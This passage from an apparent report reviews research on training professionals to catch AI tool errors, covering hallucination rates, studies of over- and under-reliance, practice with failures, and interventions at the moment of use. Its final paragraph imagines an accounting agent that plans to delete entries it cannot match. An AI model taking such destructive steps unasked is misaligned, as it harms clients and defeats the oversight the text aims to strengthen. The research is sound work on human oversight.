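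Lessons about guessing also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Artificial Analysis (2026) had changed the questions in October, so the 51% and 59% figures are not strictly comparable.

A figure is of little use in a course without the name of the test and the date. OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, and the company later changed the figure, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). A trainer who taught the 4.2% figure that week and one who taught an independent tester's 51% would have given their classes opposite impressions of the same model.

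An update can also make a tool worse in one respect while improving it in others. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher overall than its predecessor but was more likely to omit key facts on a test of questions about software code. Users who overlooked the omissions could easily conclude that the new version was better in every way.

### Adding severity and ease of detection

Coverage and error ratio give every error equal weight. Suppose an AI scribe gets the date of a past appointment wrong in 30 of 1,000 notes and leaves out an allergy in four. Doctors who read the notes notice 27 of the wrong dates but only one of the missing allergies, so three errors of each kind remain in the records. Coverage alone would favour a lesson on dates, even though a wrong date seldom harms anyone and a missing allergy can kill.

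The error ratio would also rule out the lesson on allergies. If 100 patients each mentioned an allergy and the scribe omitted four of the allergies, the ratio would be 4 ÷ 96, or about 0.04, far below the cut-off of 0.5. As tools become more accurate, fewer patterns will reach any fixed cut-off, and a course that relied on one would eventually have nothing to teach. Stringham and colleagues recognise that a lower cut-off may be needed to find the rare failures of an accurate model.

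So a course should add two measures, severity and ease of detection. Severity is how much harm an error does if nobody corrects it. Professional bodies are well placed to judge this because they see complaints and claims from many firms. Ease of detection is the share of errors that a competent person notices in ordinary work. A firm can estimate it by asking staff to review outputs that contain known errors. The course should first teach the failures that readers often miss and that do serious harm when missed.

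Cabrera and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from research on warnings. They recommend that descriptions of failures be actionable, simple and limited to behaviour that is common or has serious consequences, because people start to ignore warnings when they see too many. For the scribe, the lesson could be a single instruction to record allergies by hand, which a doctor can follow without remembering an error rate.

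### A proposed syllabus

Some knowledge about AI tools remains useful when the model changes, and some applies only to one version of one product. A syllabus should separate the two so that people do not have to relearn everything after each update or keep relying on outdated lessons.

| Part | What to teach | What the professional does |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting | Fluent, confident text may be wrong | Gives no weight to tone when judging an answer |
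| Lasting | A real source may not support the claim | Opens the source, finds the passage and confirms that it is current |
| Lasting | Output may leave out something important | Decides what ought to be there before reading it, or searches separately |
| Lasting | A leading question may produce an answer that agrees with it | Asks neutrally, then asks for the opposing case |
| Tool-specific | The tool's main failure patterns, with near misses | Follows the instruction attached to each pattern |
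| Tool-specific | What the tool does when it lacks an answer | Treats answers to obscure questions as possible guesses, or looks elsewhere |
| Tool-specific | What the tool covers, what it was set to find and what it can do on its own | Decides whether it suits the task and which steps need approval |

The lasting part is short enough to fit in the general AI courses that several regulators already recommend. Some of it may need revising one day, since developers could largely train models out of agreeing with their users. The warning about fluent text should last longer, partly because many tests encourage guessing. They don't penalize wrong answers, so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that declines to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) designed its own test to address this problem.

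The "human-AI card" that Mozannar and colleagues gave their participants is a good starting point for the tool-specific part. This one-page summary described the AI's inputs and outputs, the source of its training data, and the average accuracy of the AI and of unaided people. It also showed where performance differed from that average. For the traffic-light task, the card listed the AI's overall accuracy as 78%, but only 62% for images with between one and four lights. The second figure would be more useful to a driver, because the AI is most likely to mislead her on those images.

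A professional version should add the tool's version number, the severity of each failure, an instruction and a review date. The entry for the invented research tool might read:

> When tested in December 2026, version 3 got 40 of 100 quotations from old cases wrong, accounting for 40% of all errors found. The severity is high in court filings, and these errors are often missed because the case is real. Lawyers can check for them by comparing the quotation with the judgment. Dates of old cases were reliable. This entry is due for review by March 2027, or at the next update if sooner.

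The card should hold only a handful of such entries. Stringham and colleagues note that five patterns burden the learner more than one, and a lawyer with 20 will probably remember none of them when she needs to. A new entry should replace a less serious one.

The review date matters because users can't easily tell when an entry has expired. If the old error rate was high, a short test can show that something has changed. A tool that still misquoted 40% of old judgments would get ten quotations in a row right only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), so a librarian who sees ten correct quotations in a row can be fairly sure that the tool no longer fails that often. Showing that the lesson is no longer needed takes a much longer test. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, she would need 149 correct quotations in a row. If the failure is severe, the entry should stay on the card until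 somebody has done the longer test.

But retesting old entries can't reveal a new kind of failure. If the update has fixed the quotations but made the tool more likely to leave out dissenting judgments, the librarian could check 149 quotations and find nothing wrong. She also needs a fresh sample of the firm's ordinary work, marked by someone who knows what a complete answer would contain.

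## Whether lessons about AI change how people rely on it

A course on an AI tool's failures is useful if the people who take it accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones. Researchers have tested lessons about AI on school pupils, doctors and consultants, with conflicting results, partly because they measured different things. A lesson can look successful if researchers count only the wrong answers people accepted, but unsuccessful if they also count the right answers people rejected.

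### What a warning costs

Suppose trainee accountants use an AI tool to sort 100 payments into tax categories. The tool gets 90 right, and the trainees would get about 67 right without it. Their firm then warns them that the tool makes mistakes, and they become more suspicious of it.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 90 | 2 | 11 |
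| Over-reliance | 60% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 2% | 12% |
| Payments finally sorted correctly | 92.0 | 90.3 |

The warning cut over-reliance by a third, and the trainees' work got worse. They rejected two more wrong answers and replaced two-thirds of them with right ones, a gain of 1.3 payments. But they also rejected nine more right answers and got a third of those wrong, a loss of three. In general, if *p* is the chance that a user finds the right answer after rejecting the tool's:

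change in correct answers = *p* × (extra wrong answers rejected) − (1 − *p*) × (extra right answers rejected)

In this example the warning helps only if *p* is above 9/11, or about 82%. Trainees who open the invoice whenever they doubt the tool might be right 95% of the time, so they would gain 1.9 payments and lose about 0.5. The same warning can therefore help people who have a reliable way to check and harm people who guess.

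The warning does more harm when the tool is more accurate. If the tool gets 98 payments right and the warning changes the two rates by as much as before, the guessing trainees gain 0.3 correct payments and lose 3.3. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but a firm might accept three small errors to avoid one large one. It also assumes that *p* is the same for both kinds of payment, though the payments the tool gets wrong may well be harder for the trainees too.

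A trial should therefore report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, because a single score can hide what happened. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment on how to display AI advice. People relied on the advice appropriately in 61.8% of cases with the simplest display and 66.9% with the most detailed one. People with the detailed display scored higher because they followed the advice more often and it was usually right, not because they were better at telling good advice from bad. Across the whole experiment, the AI was correct in about two-thirds of the cases where people overrode it.

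It also helps to know what people would have answered without the tool. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 doctors' answers to the same cases with and without a language model. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. Doctors adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and their own was wrong. When their own answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept theirs 64.6% of the time, so wrong advice led them to give up a correct answer in more than a third of such cases. The mammogram study lacked this comparison. The study of 46 doctors did not test a lesson, but its design would be a good way to test one.

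### A four-minute text

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a one-page lesson on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. All of them read a general introduction to ChatGPT. About half, chosen at random, also read how it predicts text, what its limitations are and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. They spent about four minutes reading. Everyone then attempted eight maths puzzles, each with a solution suggested by ChatGPT. Four of the suggestions were wrong.

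Overall, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Those who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% and the others 55.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But those who had read the longer text rejected 36.8% of the right suggestions, compared with 19.1% for the others, and that difference was significant.

The study is too small to rule out that the text affected over-reliance. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. The estimated increase in under-reliance is also imprecise, with an interval from about 2 to 33 points.

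Rejecting a wrong suggestion helped these pupils only a little. They did so 69 times and then found the right answer 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among the four options. Pupils who rejected a right suggestion always got the puzzle wrong, because Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options to stop pupils from skipping past it. On these figures, the text led the average pupil to solve about 0.1 more puzzles out of eight by rejecting wrong suggestions, and 0.7 fewer by rejecting right ones. The loss would be smaller in real work, where someone who rejects a right answer can still arrive at it independently.

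It isn't clear why the text failed. The pupils who read it said they had learned how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they reported hardly more new knowledge of its limitations than the other group did. They may have known about those already. The text also didn't make them think for longer, as both groups took about 1.6 minutes to decide whether to use a suggestion. Pupils who spent longer on the wrong suggestions accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on the right ones also rejected more of them, so telling people to slow down might just make them reject more suggestions, right or wrong.

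Other short texts have worked. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which five minutes of reading reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin in which over-reliance fell after people were warned that an AI performs worse on data unlike what it has seen before. Puppart and Aru suggest that the results may differ because people trust the simulated systems in earlier experiments differently from ChatGPT. Another possible reason is that Chiang and Yin's warning described a particular condition in which the AI fails, as a good failure pattern does, rather than just the fact that it can fail.

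Distrusting AI in general may not protect people from a specific falsehood. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a lesson about AI as a source of information lowered people's trust in it, but specific misinformation from an AI still influenced their reasoning as much as before. Similarly, the Delaware lawyer's courses gave him no particular reason to doubt the sentence about *Perconti*.

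### A two-hour workshop

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, got better results from a longer lesson that included practice. They studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, of whom 76 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. At the workshop, pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, then discussed some faulty answers together. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt.

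Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the pupils didn't know this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
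| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for complete prompts. This is roughly what a teacher would want, since the pupils became less easily satisfied with bad prompts but not clearly more dismissive of good ones. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answer was correct also matched the quality of the prompt more closely.

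The evidence that the workshop made participants more discerning is weaker than it appears in the table. The workshop's effect was not significantly larger for incomplete prompts than for complete ones, and the groups did not differ significantly on a standard measure of how well they told the two apart. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly made participants more likely to act on the problems they noticed. If so, it improved the last of the five steps between a known failure and a corrected one.

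Pupils who had not attended the workshop scored about four points lower on problems where they replaced a complete prompt than on problems where they accepted it. Pupils who had attended scored no lower when they replaced it. Their suspicion did them less harm because they knew what a good prompt should contain, and the workshop seems to have raised their *p* in the calculation above.

For a regulator, the main difficulty is that accepting a poor prompt differs from accepting a wrong answer. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, which is most of what a lawyer has to do with a draft brief. The two groups may also have differed in scientific ability, because Clerc and colleagues assigned pupils to the workshop by class timetable and not at random. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they might have done worse than those who took it.

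### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Professionals can be misled even after much longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The entry criteria, listed in FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice.

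Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other doctors, who did not know which group each participant was in, then graded the reasoning.

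Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9%, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the harm of a planted error because three of the six cases in the flawed group had none. If the doctors in that group did as well as the other group on those three cases, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so accuracy probably fell further among those who read the bad advice.

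The trial by Qazi and colleagues can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every doctor in both groups had taken the course. The trial compared good advice with bad advice. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points to the same planted errors, the course prevented almost half of the damage. If they would have lost 14, the course was useless against these errors, and if they would have lost eight, it made matters worse. To find out, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each receiving either sound or flawed advice, and would compare the drop among trained doctors with the drop among untrained ones.

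In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that any wrong information has this effect. A doctor who reads a mistaken referral letter or a misprinted textbook will also do worse than one who reads a correct version, but that doesn't show a bias towards letters or textbooks. This is a good objection to calling the trial's result automation bias. To show that people defer to machines in particular, the trial would have needed a group that received the same errors from another source. The experiment in Sánchez's review that attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert found little sign of such deference.

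Even if the reply is right, the course fell short of one of its aims. It was meant partly to teach doctors to evaluate AI output critically, and many of them still missed clinically significant errors. The reply, if right, would also affect what a course should contain. Doctors who are vulnerable to wrong information from anyone may gain less from learning how language models work than from a habit of reaching their own diagnosis before they read someone else's.

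### What trained doctors gain

A companion trial found that doctors taught about language models can benefit a great deal from using one. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors in Pakistan first took training that included the capabilities and limitations of these models. Researchers randomly gave some access to a model, while the rest used conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning and the others 42.6%. Both groups took about ten minutes a case.

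An earlier American trial of 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine found no significant benefit from access to GPT-4 (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions that result and adds that doctors may benefit more when the model comes with AI-literacy training.

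The comparison is a poor test of that claim, which may still be true. Without the model, the Pakistani doctors scored 42.6% and the American doctors 74%, so the Pakistani doctors had far more room to improve. The countries and the doctors were different, and neither trial compared trained doctors with untrained ones. The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it. Under-reliance probably explains some of that gap, which would mean the training had not taught them when to accept the model's answer. The score isn't enough to confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish between rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice.

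There appears to be no 2026 trial in which researchers taught some lawyers, auditors or doctors about AI failures, left others untaught and compared how the two groups handled right and wrong output. The newest work on doctors, like the older trials, does not make this comparison. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* studied nudges given at the moment of use and enrolled 72 doctors, all of whom had AI training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked with a chatbot. It notes that there has been little evaluation of such training at this stage.

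### The 2023 experiment with consultants

The closest thing to the missing trial is a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, then at Harvard Business School, and colleagues. They tested more than 700 people at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4 without any instruction, and some used GPT-4 with an overview of how to use it.

Somers's *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers' productivity* describes the two tasks. In one, consultants thought up a new shoe and planned its launch, which GPT-4 could do well. In the other, they read interviews and financial data and recommended which of three brands a company should invest in. The researchers designed the second task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

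| Compared with consultants without AI | GPT-4 only | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the shoe task | 38% higher | 42.5% higher |
| Performance on the brand task | 13 percentage points lower | 24 percentage points lower |

The consultants who had the overview did slightly better when the model was good at the task and much worse when it wasn't. The overview most likely made them more willing to follow the model in both cases. The detailed display in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had a similar effect: people relied on the advice more but were no better at telling good advice from bad.

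An explicit warning didn't help much either. According to BCG Henderson Institute's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* (2023), even participants told that the tool might give wrong answers did not challenge its output. Dell'Acqua told Somers that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The consultants with AI also justified their recommendations better, including the wrong ones, which would make their mistakes harder for a manager to catch.

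This experiment should not settle the matter for professional training. It used GPT-4, which is long out of date, and the brand task contained a single trap that the researchers deliberately built. The overview taught people how to use the tool rather than focusing on how it fails. But many firms' introductory sessions are probably closer to that overview than to a list of failure patterns with near misses. A firm that teaches its staff to write good prompts and adds a sentence about hallucinations could make them both more productive and less careful.

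### Self-rated AI literacy

People's answers about how much they understand after a course seem to be a poor predictor of how they will behave, though asking them is the easiest way to evaluate the course. Clerc and colleagues gave pupils a questionnaire about generative AI, asking whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and found its answers reliable. Scores barely correlated with the pupils' final marks (0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and did not reliably predict whether they accepted poor prompts or asked follow-up questions. The questionnaire had not been validated for that age group, so a better one might predict more.

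Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, studied older students. They gave 50 computing students 14 programming problems with suggestions from an AI assistant, and six of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. Here too, students who rated their own AI literacy highly were not significantly better at avoiding over-reliance or under-reliance. With only 50 students, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not have reached significance, so a small benefit remains possible.

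Programming knowledge was more useful. Students who rated theirs higher rejected fewer good suggestions (a correlation of −0.44) and relied on the assistant more appropriately overall (0.37), but they were not significantly better at rejecting flawed suggestions. A tax specialist may similarly find it easier to recognise a good answer about tax than a plausible bad one, and more study of AI would not change that.

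A satisfaction survey could be misleading, because in the same experiment the students who trusted the assistant more at the end, and those who were happier with it, had accepted more of its flawed suggestions. Pitts and colleagues suspect a loop in which accepting a suggestion without noticing an error makes a student trust the next one more. But students who said afterwards that they had relied on the assistant too readily were usually right.

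Self-ratings are also easy to raise. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 American adults took an interactive tutorial in which they played a language model in training, while 133 others did a control activity. The tutorial group then rated their AI literacy higher, at 55.2 points against 51.4, but trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. The study measured resistance to persuasion, so it can't show whether people who took the tutorial would accept fewer wrong answers at work.

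Some research does link familiarity with AI to better reliance on it. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar". They also cite a 2023 study by Horowitz and Kahn, which found that people with more background knowledge of AI tended to over-rely and under-rely on it less. But these studies compared people who already differed. Someone who has spent years learning about machine learning may be unusually sceptical or unusually fond of hard problems, and a three-hour course will not give those traits to everyone who attends.

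### Why some lessons worked

The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which part of the training matters. The table lists the main differences among the four studies that are most informative about training.

| Study | Lesson | Untrained group using AI? | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Four minutes of reading | Yes | Wrong suggestions accepted, right ones rejected | No significant change in the first; the second rose |
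| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop with practice | Yes | Poor prompts accepted, follow-up questions, final scores | All three improved |
| Qazi and colleagues | 20-hour course | No | Diagnostic accuracy with sound and flawed advice | Flawed advice lowered it by 14 points |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Overview of how to use GPT-4 | Yes | Performance on one task that suited the tool and one that didn't | Slightly better on the first, worse on the second |

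The length of a course alone explains little of its effect on how people rely on AI. In Morrill and Noetel's study, five minutes of reading reduced both kinds of error, while doctors with 20 hours of training still followed bad advice. A regulator has no good reason to expect that doubling a course's hours will halve the number of AI errors people accept.

Practice is a more promising explanation. The French pupils judged real answers and revised real prompts, while the Estonian pupils only read. What people practise probably matters too. The doctors' course had a practical part, but practice writing prompts may not involve finding plausible mistakes in a diagnosis. Even practice with feedback had mixed results in Mozannar and colleagues' experiments.

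The delay before testing doesn't explain the difference. Puppart and Aru tested pupils immediately after they had read the text, when they should have remembered it best, yet Clerc and colleagues found a larger effect after waiting two days. But two days is very short compared with the year that may pass between a surveyor's training sessions under the RICS standard, and a lesson that still works after two days may have worn off a few months later.

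The French and Estonian results probably differ mainly because the studies measured different outcomes. Clerc and colleagues' clearest improvements were in accepting prompts and asking follow-up questions, and a pupil can do both well with the information in front of her. She can see that a question is vague by comparing it with the problem she has to solve, but to see that an answer is wrong, she has to know the subject or look it up, even if she knows how a language model works. On this reading, the two results are compatible, because lessons can change how people use a tool fairly quickly but are much less likely to help them spot its mistakes.

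A short workshop might well teach a lawyer to ask neutral questions and to open every decision her research tool cites. If she opens them all, she will find a misquoted sentence whether or not it looked suspicious.

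## Practice with errors and prompts at the moment of use

A lawyer who has learned to open every source can find it hard to keep doing so after finding nothing wrong with the first 99. Pilots and control-room operators have a similar problem with automated systems that nearly always work. Researchers have tried instructing them to check and letting them see the system fail during training. Newer experiments change the interface instead, for example by making people wait before they can accept an answer.

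### Orders to verify

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments in which students flew a simple flight simulator. In one, a computer aid announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and indicated which button to press. It failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.2. The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly 89 times out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

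Skitka then tried to reduce such errors among 144 other students, some working alone and some in pairs. This time the aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. All the students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right, but Skitka gave three groups different training.

| What the group learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
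|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to over-rely on such aids in two ways, which they can avoid | 2.59 |

Only the third group did significantly better. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and nothing reduced that number. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, but neither this prompt nor a second crew member had a significant effect. The result for the second crew member is discouraging for firms that rely on a second reader.

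A professional rule that only requires people to "verify the output" puts them in much the same position as Skitka's second group. Those students could check an instruction by glancing at another part of the screen, but still followed more than half of the wrong ones. The lesson that helped was about people's habits, so a course on how a tool fails should probably also cover how its users fail. But Skitka tested the students soon after the lesson and counted only these two kinds of error. The third group may also have ignored more of the good instructions.

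Holding people responsible did not clearly help either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried making pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits more accountable during simulated flights, but this did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable regardless of this checked more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared. A surveyor who writes up her reliability decision at the end of the day could similarly record, in good faith, a check she never made.

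### Training with real failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failures. The researchers trained 23 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of ten faults during practice, and an experimenter told these students afterwards how well they had detected faults. For the others, the aid worked perfectly.

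In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

| Error in the test | Practised with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice with missed alarms also led people to open more readings when nothing seemed wrong, 19 a minute compared with 14 for the others. But when checking the aid's diagnoses, both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed.

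Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that used the opposite training. Trainees who had received false diagnoses cross-checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not monitor the system more closely when it was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed. At a law firm, practice with invented cases probably won't make anyone look for missing ones, so the exercise would have to include both.

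About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it, so opening the source is not always enough to catch an error. A lawyer who expects a decision to support her sentence may read the right page and not notice that it doesn't.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which arises when several tasks compete for people's attention. The review is right about training if "prevented" means "eliminated", since students in every group in the experiments above went on making both kinds of error. But those experiments also suggest that training can reduce errors. Skitka's lesson cut the number of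 wrong instructions followed by about a third, and practice with missed alarms had a very large effect on responses to the first one. A regulator can reasonably require training that reduces errors, but should not let people check less because they have had it.

### When practice lowers reliance

The control-room results have not held consistently for newer AI. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested how well 234 people could tell real hotel reviews from fake ones with advice from an AI that was right in eight out of ten cases. Between two rounds of ten reviews, 177 participants practised on another eight. They judged whether the AI's advice was correct, adjusted the words it had highlighted as evidence, and then received feedback on what they had missed. The other 57 did the same eight reviews without feedback.

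| People who practised | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | 62% | 70% |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 36% | 39% |

People who had practised relied on the AI less but were no better at resisting its mistakes. Their accuracy also fell, and the drop was significant in one of the researchers' tests. But the changes did not differ significantly between people who had practised and those who had not, so part of the decline may be fatigue, as the whole session took 51 minutes on average.

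He and colleagues suspect that people saw too much of the AI's weakness too early. Its advice was wrong in four of the eight practice cases but only two of every ten real ones, so the practice made the tool look less accurate than it was. Yet people thought it was right about six times in ten both before and after the practice, when the true figure was eight. The practice did not correct this underestimate, and telling people the true figure might have worked better.

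The students in the control room also had independent evidence, unlike the people judging hotel reviews. The students could open a reading and find the fault, but nobody can look up whether a stranger really stayed at a hotel. If this explains the difference, practice should work better for a lawyer with a law library than for a doctor who has only her memory of a consultation.

Based on these results, a firm could fairly cheaply build an exercise from perhaps 50 outputs of its own tool on its own kind of work, with errors at roughly the rate found in testing. Some errors would be false statements and others would be omissions. Staff would check the outputs using the sources they normally have, then see which errors they had missed, which correct outputs they had rejected, and how often the tool was right. Nobody has shown that such an exercise works with current language models, but it avoids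 the most obvious faults of the exercises that didn't work.

### Answering first

A doctor who records her own diagnosis before seeing the software's has something to compare it with. Recording a diagnosis first is the simplest of what researchers call cognitive forcing functions, measures that interrupt a person who might otherwise accept an answer automatically.

Answering a question before seeing the AI's suggestion gives only partial protection against the AI's errors. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions each about meals for managing diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people who had been right dropped their answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). Across all the questions, accuracy rose only from about 65% to 68%, although the AI was right on about 78% of them. The experiment had no group that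 saw the AI's suggestion first, so answering first may still have prevented some errors.

Doctors may be able to consult AI either before or after forming their own opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis, compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second one.

Answering first also takes much longer in some jobs than in others. A radiologist can note a category in seconds, but a lawyer who drafts a whole brief before asking the tool to draft it has no use for the tool. She could instead list the three or four authorities she expects to see, which takes a few minutes and gives her some chance of noticing that one is missing.

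### Confidence, sources and pauses

Chen and colleagues also tested additions to the screen, with 18 people seeing each. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy, while having the AI ask reflective questions did not. But confidence figures are useful only if they are accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty is harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive systems, so a vendor that displays "95% sure" should have to show how often such answers are right.

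Displaying sources can make users more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of 46 doctors, those who were wrong when the model was right adopted its answer 77% of the time if they judged that a source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. But doctors who were right when the model was wrong kept their own answer only 35% of the time if a source seemed to support the model, compared with 92% otherwise. The researchers apparently did not assign supportive sources at random, so other features of those answers may explain part of the gap. The results are still a warning about misgrounded citations, which gain credibility from the sources they misuse.

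The effort of checking seems to matter a great deal. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link that opens a judgment at the quoted paragraph should therefore help more than one that opens its first page, and it adds no work for the lawyer.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in a simulated AI after every case. Doctors who disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when they had reported high trust, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The same doctor may therefore need to be discouraged from relying on the AI when trust is high and encouraged to rely on it when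 trust is low.

In a separate test, members of the public answered science questions. If their trust was above eight out of ten, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide. The pause reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The researchers did not test the pause on doctors, but they did test showing both groups one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong. Showing these reasons only when trust was high cut over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting, trusting users who always saw them did worse than those who never did.

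This would be hard to copy in a clinic. The software could time its interventions only because people kept reporting their trust, which Srinivasan and Thomason could not predict well enough from behaviour alone. People also learned the right answer after each case, whereas a doctor may not learn it for weeks. A ten-second pause on each of 30 notes adds only five minutes a day, but ten seconds is enough time to reconsider a science question and far too little to read a court judgment. A sensible compromise would be to pause only when the stakes are high, such as before a prescription or a court filing.

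### Questions about a plan

AI agents often show a plan before they act, and the user can approve it without much thought. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained an error, either a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before the final review, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

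Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining them with "what if" questions was no better. Yet people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a firm that chose prompts by staff preference would have picked the less effective ones. Ghosh and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which users often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

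These questions probably succeeded where those in the diabetes experiment failed because people could compare the plan with the task in front of them, as the French pupils could with their prompts. That makes the method promising for agents. A rule could require an accountant to say, before an agent reconciles a client's books, what the agent is assuming about entries it can't match. The accountant might then discover that the agent plans to delete them.

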